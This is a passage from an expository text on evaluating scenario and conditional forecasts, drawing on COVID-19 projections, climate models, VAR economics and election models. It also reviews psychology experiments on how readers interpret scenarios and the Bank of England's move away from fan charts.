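The simplest approach is to score only the scenarios that turned out to be close to reality. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) for 14 rounds of projections released between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospitalizations and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake,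 with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread.

The evaluation began by comparing the scenarios' assumptions with later data, which was possible for 19 of the 28 factors. For 14 of these, the actual value lay between the two assumed levels for at least most of the period. Unanticipated variants were a bigger problem. In seven of the 14 rounds, one became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projections.

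To match scenarios to reality, Howerton and colleagues first dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant had passed 50% of US infections. For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the actual vaccination figures and to later estimates of the variants' properties. In half the rounds, they could not choose between two scenarios, so they gave them equal weight. This procedure kept 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

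The hub's main forecast averaged the teams' probabilities after trimming the extremes. In the matched weeks it performed as follows:

| | Cases | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Same, for the median individual model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error score relative to a flat projection | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error score relative to four-week-ahead forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

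(The error score penalizes wide intervals as well as misses, and a ratio below 1 favors the hub.)

The hub's 95% intervals missed about one outcome in five instead of one in twenty. Some of these misses may come from differences between the closest scenario and reality, but the individual teams were clearly far too confident. Combining their predictions helped a great deal.

Neither benchmark provides a fair comparison with the hub's projections. The flat projection, which assumed that the current level would continue, is easy to outperform over several months. The four-week-ahead forecasts came from a separate project that issued new ones every week, so they mostly used much more recent data than the hub had. However, the hub had an advantage over these forecasts because the evaluation used its best-matching scenario, chosen with hindsight, while the forecasts had no set of scenarios to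 choose from.

If the models responded correctly to their assumptions, the scenario whose assumptions were closest to what happened should also have had the most accurate projections. It did in 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome (57%). Because there were only four scenarios, and sometimes two matches, chance alone would have produced a fair number of these successes. In the other 18, a scenario with worse assumptions, or with weeks that should have been invalid, scored better, so errors must sometimes have canceled out.

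Projections were sometimes poor even when the scenario assumptions were accurate. The scenarios set before the Delta wave of 2021 bracketed the variant's transmissibility, but the hub missed the wave's timing and size and had its worst results. Howerton and colleagues attribute this partly to vaccine protection fading faster than expected and to people changing their behavior, neither of which the scenarios specified. In a later round, the assumed speed of waning immunity matched later research, but the projections were still poor because some models were very sensitive to the exact shape of the decline. The hub did best in the first Omicron wave, when it beat the four-week-ahead forecasts for cases and hospitalizations. Early data from South Africa had informed those scenarios, and behavior was fairly stable.

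The hub also identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, hospitalizations or deaths were rising, when hospitals most need a warning. For some decisions, the comparison between scenarios matters more than the accuracy of each projection. A health agency choosing whether to recommend a booster needs to know how the scenarios with and without it compare, and their ratio can be exactly right even if both projections are 30% too high. The evaluation did not test those comparisons because only one policy was carried out.

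How well a scenario matches what happened also depends on which outcome the forecaster scores. A 2025 evaluation of Norwegian projections, *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children*, compares four scenarios with actual admissions of children up to age five. The "business as usual" scenario, a return to prepandemic patterns, predicted that monthly admissions would peak at 915 in January 2022. They actually peaked at 1,810 in November 2021. Another scenario predicted a peak of 1,763 in January, two months late. It would score very well on the size of the peak but poorly on monthly admissions, because its prediction was less than half the actual number for November and almost five times the actual number for January.

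Some errors are visible before the scenario period begins. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections of Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) projected the course of an Ebola-type outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from July 2026 to January 2027. Under two of its three growth assumptions, the fitted curves started at 1,992 and 2,024 cumulative cases, below the 2,073 that health officials had already reported. The paper presents the results as planning scenarios, not calibrated predictions. Forecasters should check the starting point of every scenario against the data already reported.

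### Learning from differences between places

Scoring only the scenario closest to what happened leaves the others unchecked. When a model covers many places, differences between them provide some evidence about the other scenarios. If vaccination reached 60% in one state and 80% in another, outcomes in the first state are some evidence of what would have happened in the second with lower vaccination.

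In one of two approaches that Howerton and Lessler describe, the analyst regresses actual hospitalizations on vaccination across the states, uses the fit to estimate W(s) for each state under each scenario, and compares the projections with these estimates. This works only if the regression accounts for other differences between highly and less vaccinated states, such as age and income. The regression may also miss effects such as herd immunity, where the benefit of additional vaccinations depends on how many people are already vaccinated.

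The other way is to rerun the model for each state with its actual vaccination level, calculate the errors, and estimate how they change with vaccination. This keeps the model's own representation of herd immunity, but the modelers have to rerun it without using anything they learned in the meantime, and they have an incentive to cheat. Howerton and Lessler suggest building, beforehand, a simplified version of the model that approximates its prediction at any vaccination level. They generally prefer the regression if a good one is available, and think comparing both methods is safest.

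### Rescoring old climate projections

Climate scientists face the same problem and have only one planet to observe. A projection of global warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, which no physical model can predict. According to the blog RealClimate (2019), some old projections assumed a carbon dioxide concentration of 450 parts per million by 2020, far above the actual level, and would have overestimated warming even if their physics had been perfect.

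Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared projected and observed warming per decade. Then they compared the amount of warming for each unit of forcing, the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They expressed this as the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide:

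implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square meter is the forcing from a doubling. Dividing by forcing puts a model that assumed high emissions on the same footing as one that assumed low emissions. A projection passed if the 95% interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

| | Passed after adjusting for forcing | Failed after adjusting | Total |
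|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before adjusting | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Failed before adjusting | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 14 | 3 | 17 |

The 1970 projection, the only one that passed before the adjustment but not after, had two errors that canceled. Its model left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made it respond too strongly, and every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low.

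The best-known projections in the test are three that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. Their middle scenario overestimated warming by about 54%, and its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model still warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing, and the error in forcing explains only about half of the overestimate. The scenario passed the test because the uncertainty in the observations was large enough to cover the remaining difference.

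The average skill score across all the projections was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no warming. So the rise from 10 passes to 14 does not mean the errors shrank on average. Adding the uncertainty about past forcing made the test easier for some models to pass.

The adjustment also assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. After the adjustment, Hansen's high and middle scenarios were consistent with observations, but the low one, from the same model, was not. Its forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, but the temperature in such a scenario keeps rising for some time as the oceans continue to warm. RealClimate adds that the right correction is not obvious, because different kinds of forcing can have different effects and their actual size is still uncertain. The results are good evidence that the models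 captured how global temperature responds to a gradual rise in forcing, but weaker evidence that they captured the response to a sudden halt in emissions growth.

Phella, Gabriel and Martins (2025), in *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?*, did not make this adjustment when they forecast global temperature one year ahead from 2016 to 2023 under an assumed high-emissions path. The average squared error was 0.0244, compared with 0.0211 for the same model without the assumption. The larger error could mean that the assumed path was wrong or that the model misestimated how temperature responds to it, and, as they acknowledge, eight years are too few for a powerful test.

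### Giving an economic model the actual interest rate

Economists can rerun a VAR with the path that a variable really took. Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, developed tests based on this idea. In their simplest example, a model forecasts inflation one quarter ahead given the federal funds rate. When both surprises have a standard deviation of 1,

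conditional error = baseline error for inflation − ρ × (baseline error for the interest rate − error in the assumed interest rate),

where ρ is the correlation between the two surprises. With the actual interest rate as the condition, the last term is zero, and any remaining error comes from the model. The test therefore evaluates the model's ability to make conditional forecasts, not any forecast that a central bank actually published with an assumed path.

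A model can forecast inflation well and still produce poor scenarios, because a wrong ρ has no effect on its one-quarter baseline forecast. In one simulation, Clark and McCracken changed the true correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 when the forecasts began. A test comparing the accuracy of conditional and baseline forecasts detected the change up to 94.5% of the time. In the same setting, a standard test of the baseline forecasts alone raised an alarm 13% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate of 10%.

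They then applied the tests to a seven-variable VAR of the US economy. For each quarter from 1991 to 2007, they compared the baseline with a forecast given the actual federal funds rate for the next eight quarters. The typical errors, in percentage points at an annual rate, were:

| | Four quarters ahead: baseline | Given the actual rate | Eight quarters ahead: baseline | Given the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
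| GDP growth | 2.35 | 2.01 | 2.13 | 2.28 |
| Investment growth | 6.84 | 5.91 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Inflation | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.36 |

Knowing future interest rates improved all three forecasts one year ahead but made the growth and investment forecasts worse two years ahead. If the model were right, the extra information should have helped at every horizon. However, the shortfall was statistically significant in only two of the 12 combinations of variable and horizon tested, and seventeen years contain few independent two-year periods, so most of the shortfall could be chance.

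Passing such a test doesn't show that interest rates affect growth, because the Federal Reserve sets rates partly in response to the economy. Suppose that the interest rate has no effect on growth, that growth surprises have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the Federal Reserve moves its rate by half of any growth surprise, plus an independent change with a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope of growth on the interest rate is then 1, and knowing the actual rate cuts the standard error of the growth forecast from 1 point to 0.71, because the rate partly reflects the growth surprise.

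This model would pass every test of its conditional forecasts, because low rates do accompany low growth in this economy. But someone who used it to predict the effect of a one-point rate cut would expect growth to fall by a point, when the true effect is zero. A match with the actual path can therefore validate a conditional forecast without validating the predicted effect of an intervention. To test that effect, an economist would need to know which rate changes were the central bank's own decisions, and identifying those changes requires the same untestable assumptions as the scenario itself.

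Longer paths make the problem worse. In the application above, even the forecast for the first quarter used interest rates from the following seven quarters, by which time the Fed had seen the first quarter's growth and reacted to it. Vaccination has a similar problem, because people may get vaccinated when hospitals fill up. The problem is smaller for the climate projections, because emissions have so far depended much more on economic growth and technology than on temperature.

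### Giving an election model the actual national swing

Election forecasters can separate their errors in the same way. When a forecast does badly, most of the error usually comes from one national miss that affects every state. A forecaster who saved the draws can condition on the actual national vote, either by filtering the draws or with the regression formula used earlier for Florida, and then check whether the model predicted each state correctly given that miss.

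Suppose the model had the Democrats ahead by 2 points nationally, and the Republicans win by 2. Two states have the same forecast, and each has a regression slope of 1 on the national vote:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | Democrats by 1 | Democrats by 1 |
| Actual result | Republicans by 5 | Democrats by 1 |
| Error in the baseline | 6 points | 0 |
| Expected given the national result | Republicans by 3 | Republicans by 3 |
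| Error given the national result | 2 points | 4 points |

The baseline forecast matched the result in the second state, but the model's prediction given the national vote was more accurate in the first. If the standard deviation of each state's result given the national vote is 2 points, the first state's error is ordinary and the second's is fairly large. Over many states, about 95% of these errors should be within two standard deviations. If nearly all of them are much smaller than that, the model includes too much state-specific uncertainty, as Gelman suspected of FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast.

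The rule for joint probabilities splits a forecast's overall score along the same line:

log p(nation, states) = log p(nation) + log p(states | nation).

The first term on the right is higher when the model forecasts the national vote well, and the second is higher when it forecasts the state results well given that vote. Comparing two models on the second term shows which one better predicted the pattern across states, even if both got the national swing wrong.

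The 2026 midterms would be a good place to try this. According to the Associated Press estimate in Mesa's post-election article, the Democrats won about 255 House seats, just above the range of 211 to 253 in FiftyPlusOne's August forecast. If the forecast's draws that match the actual national vote typically have about 255 Democratic seats, the miss came from the national vote, but if they typically have 240, the model's translation of votes into seats was also wrong. In late July, the polls-only component of FiftyPlusOne's model allowed about 4 points for further national movement and about 5 for movement in an individual race, with more for races without polls. The first allowance can be checked against the national result, and the second against the errors in individual seats given that result.

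Existing accuracy figures are for baseline forecasts, not scenario predictions. In tests on the elections from 2016 to 2024, using only data available at the time, the favorite in FiftyPlusOne's model lost 83 of 2,129 races. But most House seats are so safe that any reasonable method would call them correctly. A harder benchmark is to add the actual national swing to each seat's previous result. If a model given the same swing can't beat this rule, its polls and other local information haven't improved its predictions.

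Using saved draws avoids one weakness of the epidemic evaluations. The draws already contain the model's predictions for every plausible national vote, so nobody has to rerun the model with hindsight. But the national vote is the sum of the local votes, so supplying it forces the local errors to roughly cancel across the country. This makes the predictions more accurate than anyone could have achieved before the election. The check is useful for comparing models and testing their local uncertainty, but not for estimating how accurate the next forecast will be.

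Each election also has only one national swing. We can use the fifty state results to check whether the model was right about the states' relative positions at that swing, but not whether it would have been right in a landslide. The states' errors are not independent either. If the model misses Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in the same direction, it may have made one mistake about the Midwest rather than three separate ones. It would help to repeat the check for the seven elections from 2012 to 2024 that FiftyPlusOne has already simulated, although its designers knew those results when they built the model.

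These checks don't work for scenarios that replace an input instead of supposing an event, because no election result can make it true that the fundamentals-based projection "should have been" 52% instead of 54%. The forecaster can only compare how well the two versions predict over many elections. In the earlier example, the two projections gave a candidate a 64% and a 77% chance of a majority. If 77% is correct, it would take about 76 such elections, on average, before the record of who won favored it by odds of 20 to 1. Scoring the vote shares instead would reduce this to about 44, or 176 years of presidential elections.

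## Experiments on how people read scenarios

A conditional forecast adds no evidence, so it should not change a reader's view of the baseline. Psychology experiments give several reasons to doubt that readers' views stay unchanged, although most used written stories rather than a model's predictions.

### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game but had no effect on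 their predictions of the team's season record.

Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no further difference. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event's probability by how easily it comes to mind. In a review of similar experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler instead argued that people who imagine or explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they frame the question, weigh the evidence and search for more, in ways that favor that possibility over the alternatives.

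If Koehler is right, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Reading a conditional forecast is such a task. A reader who supposes that the Democrats win the House might then put the chance of a House win above the 86% in FiftyPlusOne's August forecast. If the reader's figure rose to 95%, their estimate of the chance of a Democratic Senate would rise from 55% to about 60% under the averaging rule, even if they understood both conditional figures.

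The effect extends beyond stated probabilities to behavior. Gregory and colleagues (1982) found that homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. Hirt and Markman (1995) removed the bias by having people explain two possible outcomes of an event instead of one, as long as the alternative was plausible.

Plausibility may not be enough when people care about the outcome. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked students to write a scenario for finishing a school assignment. The students then predicted when they would finish if the scenario came true, and when they really expected to finish. The averages for the 78 students in the first experiment were:

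| | Best-case scenario | Realistic scenario | Worst-case scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish if the scenario came true | 2.4 days early | 1.4 days early | 0.7 days late |
| Finish they really expected | 1.5 days early | 1.1 days early | 1.4 days early |
| Their rating of the scenario's plausibility (0–10) | 7.4 | 8.6 | 4.2 |

Students who wrote the worst-case scenario understood that it meant missing the deadline, but their real predictions were no more cautious than anyone else's. Two-thirds of all the students finished later than they had predicted. In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting when someone else would finish, which suggests that the students ignored their own pessimistic scenarios partly because they did not want them to come true.

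Supporters of a candidate have a similar motive. Hayes (1936) found that in the 1932 US election, over 90% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win, and over 70% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Such readers may follow the logic of an unwelcome scenario without changing their expectations. This is the correct response for someone who accepts the baseline forecast, because the baseline already includes the scenario. The students were wrong to ignore their scenarios because their original predictions had left out setbacks.

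### Detailed stories

Adding a detail to a scenario cannot raise its probability, but it often makes the scenario more convincing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested 115 participants at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion.

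The longer story is a special case of the shorter one, so it cannot be more probable. Psychologists call the mistake of judging it more probable the conjunction fallacy. Here, mentioning the invasion gave analysts a reason for the break in relations that those who saw only the shorter question apparently did not think of. Similarly, readers of an article about how a candidate loses Pennsylvania but wins the election through North Carolina and Nevada may think that route is more likely than a win without Pennsylvania by any route.

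People make this error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey fitted each description, 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 25% made the mistake when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) ran a joint experiment to settle a disagreement about the reasons, and found that counts do not always remove the error.

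Forecasts based on draws can easily supply such counts. In the midterm forecast, the Democrats won the House in 86 of every 100 draws and both chambers in 53, so readers can easily see that the second group is part of the first. With a written scenario, readers have to work this out themselves.

### Scenarios and confidence

Organizations often use several scenarios in long-range planning to prevent overconfidence in any single forecast. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast a quantity, such as the murder rate in Chicago, over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. People who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one.

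However, the number and type of scenarios also affected the ranges people gave around their forecasts. Asking readers how confident they feel is therefore a poor substitute for asking what range of outcomes they expect.

Paul Schoemaker (1993) had found the opposite with MBA students, who widened their ranges after working with scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that Schoemaker had no control group and that the students chose familiar subjects, such as their companies' profit margins. Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that confidence rose in studies where researchers supplied the scenarios and fell where participants wrote their own. The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered. An interactive election map falls between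 supplied and self-written scenarios, since the reader chooses the condition and the model supplies the consequences.

Phadnis and colleagues also tested scenarios on professionals, in workshops where transport executives and public planners judged real infrastructure projects for the next 30 years. Each expert first worked with one scenario and later heard about all of them. At a state transportation department, 55% of the 343 judgments changed in either the recommendation or the expert's confidence in it, and the share in favor of investing fell from 80% to 73%. At a port, 69% of 285 judgments changed, but average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814.

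Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned the experts in these workshops to scenarios, within each type of organization. After working with a single scenario, experts became more favorable to a project if it was useful in that scenario and less favorable if it was not. These workshops had no control group either, and some experts would have changed their answers between two questionnaires without any scenario, but random changes of mind would not produce this pattern. The scenario, or the group discussion of it, influenced what experts recommended for the real future, even though they knew it was only one of several possibilities.

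### Best and worst cases beside a demand forecast

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested whether opposite scenarios balance out when people read both. The participants were 68 business students in a forecasting course. Each student saw charts of weekly sales for six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's sales, stated the probability that this forecast would be within 5% of actual sales, and decided how many units to make. One group saw only the charts. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other. A mild pessimistic scenario, for example, described a dispute with a supplier that might lower demand somewhat.

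The sales figures were random variation around a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. The table compares the groups, using the students' stated probabilities to work out how much variation they expected:

| | No scenarios | Mild pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the forecast (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Expected standard deviation for steadier products (actual: 12.5) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
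| Expected standard deviation for more variable products (actual: 25) | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Expected total sales under the production plan (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |

Scenarios made the forecasts about 40% less accurate. This is a large effect, roughly one standard deviation of the differences between students in the mild group and somewhat less in the strong group. The scenarios did not significantly reduce overconfidence, which was severe in every group. The less accurate forecasts also led to worse production plans.

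The scenarios did harm because students already gave too much weight to the latest week. When a steadier product's latest sales differed from its average, students without scenarios moved their forecasts in the same direction by about 1.06 times the difference, roughly repeating the latest figure. Students with scenarios moved theirs by 1.52 times the difference, beyond the latest figure. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest change and discounted the other. A reader who sees a candidate rise in the polls might likewise focus on the election scenario that matches the rise and discount the other.

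The students did not notice the harm. They rated the scenarios 4.4 and 4.3 on a five-point scale for usefulness in making forecasts, so a forecaster can't rely on readers' approval to tell whether scenarios help.

The experiment could not show any benefit from scenarios, because the sales were unrelated to the events in them. In a real company, news of a supplier dispute could be a good reason to change a forecast. The result is a reason to be wary of plausible stories with no predictive value, but it does not imply that accurate conditional forecasts would do the same damage.

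Seeing an opposite scenario can also change how people interpret a scenario. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that a given scenario was true. People made higher forecasts under the best case, and lower forecasts under the worst case, if they had also seen the opposite scenario. This is an error, because what follows from one scenario does not depend on whether anyone has described the other. Calculating each forecast with a model avoids this error, though readers might still exaggerate the difference between the two results.

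### Scenarios beside a model's forecast

All participants in the experiment reported in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayim and Gönül, 2013) saw past demand and a model's forecast, whereas the students in the 2019 demand experiment had no statistical forecast. Participants also saw a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. They then made their own forecasts, alone and in groups. According to the summary in *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), people who had scenarios made smaller adjustments to the model's forecast. Goodwin and colleagues report that people with scenarios were also more confident in the ranges they gave.

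Smaller adjustments are an improvement only if the model is more accurate than the person adjusting it. That would have been true in the 2019 experiment, where a commercial forecasting program had an average error of 10.7 units on the same charts, compared with 16.9 for students without scenarios. Scenarios could help readers of an election forecast by making them trust a good model more, but they might also make readers trust a poor model more.

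In the 2020 experiment, 118 people saw 18 demand charts, each with a model's forecast and one scenario. The scenario's outlook and the strength of its language both had statistically significant effects on their forecasts. The strength of the language had made no difference in the 2019 experiment, where students saw opposite scenarios together and had no model's forecast. The 2020 participants then formed 59 pairs, in which the partners had opposite scenarios, and agreed on joint forecasts. The effect of a strongly worded optimistic scenario on these forecasts depended on how strongly the partner's pessimistic scenario was worded.

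None of these scenarios came with a probability, and participants had to guess how much demand would change in each. An election model supplies both numbers, so the wording should influence readers less, though they could also confuse the additional percentages.

### Win probabilities and vote shares

Gelman and colleagues describe persistent confusion between a candidate's share of the vote and chance of winning. A 60% share is a landslide, whereas a 60% chance means a nearly even race. A scenario can add to the confusion by introducing a second vote share and a second probability. On 1 September 2020, The Economist's model predicted 54% of the two-party vote for Biden and gave him an 87% chance of winning. In a simplified version of the forecast, lowering his expected share to 53.5% reduces his chance from 87.5% to 81.6%. The same scenario can therefore look trivial or substantial, depending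 on whether readers look at the change in vote share or in probability.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that forecasts stated as win probabilities made people more certain about who would win and confused many of them. In a game with money at stake, people also voted less often when the probabilities pointed to a lopsided race. If baseline forecasts have these effects, conditional forecasts could have stronger ones, because their probabilities are often closer to 0 or 100%.

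The game's results may not carry over to real elections. Gelman and colleagues point out that voting is more an act of civic engagement than an individual choice with clear costs and benefits. Someone who skips a vote in a game to save money may still vote in a real election out of duty. This objection applies to the finding about turnout but doesn't affect the finding that win probabilities confuse people.

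Experiments on charts have had mixed results. Gelman and colleagues review several in which people judged probabilities more accurately, and sometimes made better decisions, when a chart showed uncertainty as a set of possible outcomes instead of error bars. Some of these charts are animated and show one draw after another. But in a 2020 experiment by Kale, Kay and Hullman, fewer than 20% of the people who saw such animations worked out how to use them correctly.

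Many people instead judged how reliable the difference was by the distance between the two averages on the chart. This shortcut is a particular problem for scenarios because their purpose is usually to compare two forecasts. A forecaster can make the gap between a baseline and a scenario look large or small by changing the scale of the axis.

### Several forecasts at once

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published forecasts from many modeling teams, along with an ensemble forecast that combined them. In *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff showed 309 members of a US survey panel ten of the teams' forecasts, the ensemble, or both. The participants estimated the following week's cases and advised imaginary friends on whether to send an unvaccinated child to school. The friends considered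 more than 300 new cases per 100,000 people too risky.

| First display | Ten separate forecasts | Ensemble | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average width of participants' 95% interval (cases per 100,000) | 414 | 256 | 305 |
| Advised sending the child to school | 38% | 49% | 55% |

The ten forecasts included two with unusually high upper limits, and people who saw only the separate forecasts gave wider ranges and more cautious advice. The evidence on width is mixed. Average widths differed significantly among the groups, but a test based on ranks found no significant difference, so a minority of very wide answers probably accounts for much of the difference in averages.

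Yang and colleagues then showed the missing display to people who had seen only one. The ranges narrowed for those who had started with the separate forecasts and widened for those who had started with the ensemble, until the ranges no longer differed significantly among the three groups. The groups' advice did not converge, however. Only 37% of people who had started with the separate forecasts now recommended school, so the first display still influenced decisions after people had seen both.

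A second experiment, in which 316 people advised on flu vaccination, varied the order of the ten forecasts. Sorting the forecasts by width made the widest ones stand out, and participants gave an average range of 839, compared with 657 when the order was random. This difference also disappeared once they saw the ensemble. The order had no significant effect on their advice, but more than 90% of each group recommended vaccination at first, which left little room for an effect.

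Showing forecasts separately does not always make people more cautious. Yang and colleagues cite hurricane experiments in which people who saw individual storm tracks expected less damage than people who saw a cone covering the likely paths. Extreme forecasts may matter more than the number of forecasts. A set of scenarios often includes an extreme case on purpose, so it could affect readers the same way as the two high COVID-19 forecasts.

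More attention to the extremes can improve a decision. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the whole range of possible futures. They seem to have done so mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

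Whether this is better depends on what the scenarios represent. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* describes a growing body of work that favors rules such as choosing the option with the best worst-case expected result when forecasts rest on different assumptions. Such a rule makes some sense for input replacement, where nobody knows how probable the alternative assumption is, but less sense for a condition such as losing Georgia, because the model already gives that event a probability. People can still guard against an unlikely loss that would do serious harm.

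### From experiments to readers of a public forecast

Imagined outcomes and detailed stories probably also influence readers of public forecasts. Students, professional analysts and transport experts all showed some version of this effect, and Carroll's first experiment was about a presidential election. It is less certain that opposite scenarios would make these readers less accurate, because that result comes from 68 students forecasting artificial sales. The results on epidemic displays come from more varied adults, but two-thirds of those in the first experiment had a college degree, and 19% of them gave at least one inconsistent answer.

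Readers of a public forecast can also ignore the scenarios or explore only the states their candidate needs. An experiment that assigns everyone the same scenario measures the effect of reading it, but not how many people would choose to read it. Experiments about an imaginary sales contest also leave out political preferences, since few people care who wins such a contest.

None of these experiments showed people a baseline forecast together with a conditional forecast from the same fitted model. The 2013 and 2020 demand experiments came closest, but they paired a model's forecast with a story instead of a second calculation. The election experiments tested how people read unconditional forecasts, and the ten epidemic forecasts were alternative answers to the same question.

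Such an experiment would be easy to score, because the correct answers are known. Suppose everyone sees the baseline forecast, which gives the Democrats a 55% chance of winning the Senate and an 86% chance of winning the House. One randomly chosen group sees only this baseline, a second also sees the 62% conditional forecast, and a third also sees both the 62% and the 14%. Everyone then states the overall chance that the Democrats will win each chamber. If the second group gives higher answers than the first, the conditional forecast has distorted their view of the baseline. Comparing the third group with the other two would show whether the unfavorable scenario corrects the error.

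If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting an average shift of three points with 80% power would take about 390 people per group. The sample should include enough supporters of both parties to compare their responses.

A separate question could test whether readers mistake a conditional forecast for the effect of an intervention. Participants could study the earlier table of 100 draws for Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, then estimate the candidate's chance of winning Wisconsin if a local effort guaranteed Pennsylvania. The correct answer is 30%, and an answer near the conditional forecast of 67% would show this mistake even if the participant had read every number correctly.

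## Reporting scenarios beside the baseline

No experiment has tested printing a baseline forecast next to a scenario from the same model, so forecasters who publish both have to learn partly from practice. The Bank of England's record is useful because in 2026 the Bank dropped its main forecast in favor of scenarios and then brought it back.

### The case against the fan chart

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the UK's main interest rate. Its quarterly report usually contains a central projection for inflation, growth and unemployment, and since 1992 the Bank has drawn fan charts around these projections. The bands widen over time and show how likely the outcome is to fall within each range. In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

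Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended dropping the fan charts and publishing selected scenarios beside the central projection. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee based the fans on past forecast errors, then adjusted their width and tilt by judgment, with little data to support the changes and without working out what a change to one variable's fan implied for the others. Most of the journalists and market participants Bernanke interviewed thought the charts communicated little.

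Consistent fan charts would take hundreds of simulations, which Bernanke considered impractical for the Bank. A forecaster with a fitted Bayesian model already has thousands of draws in which all the outcomes vary together, so this objection doesn't apply to most election forecasts. The forecaster can also report both intervals, which show how widely outcomes could vary, and scenarios, which show what would probably accompany a particular development.

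Bernanke's criticism of the Bank of England's central projection applies to other forecasts too. The projection gives the most likely path instead of an average over all the uncertainty. It also takes future interest rates from financial markets and fiscal policy from government announcements, whether or not the Bank's policy committee believes them. In August 2022 the Bank projected high inflation and a long recession on the assumption that the government would do nothing about household energy bills, although most people expected it to act. This assumption, which the committee had not chosen, misled readers who took the projection for what the Bank expected.

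The Bank said it would accept all twelve of the review's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*.

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, avoids part of this problem by publishing a forecast of its own interest rate and using it in its economic projections. It publishes few scenarios, but they include the interest rate response it would expect to make. The European Central Bank's scenarios leave out the policy response. Bernanke warns that a scenario without a policy response overstates the damage from a shock, because the central bank would act to reduce it.

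### Scenarios without a central projection

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for February 2026 called its central projection a reasonable baseline if neither of two main risks materialized to a meaningful degree. The projection was therefore itself a scenario in which those risks stayed small.

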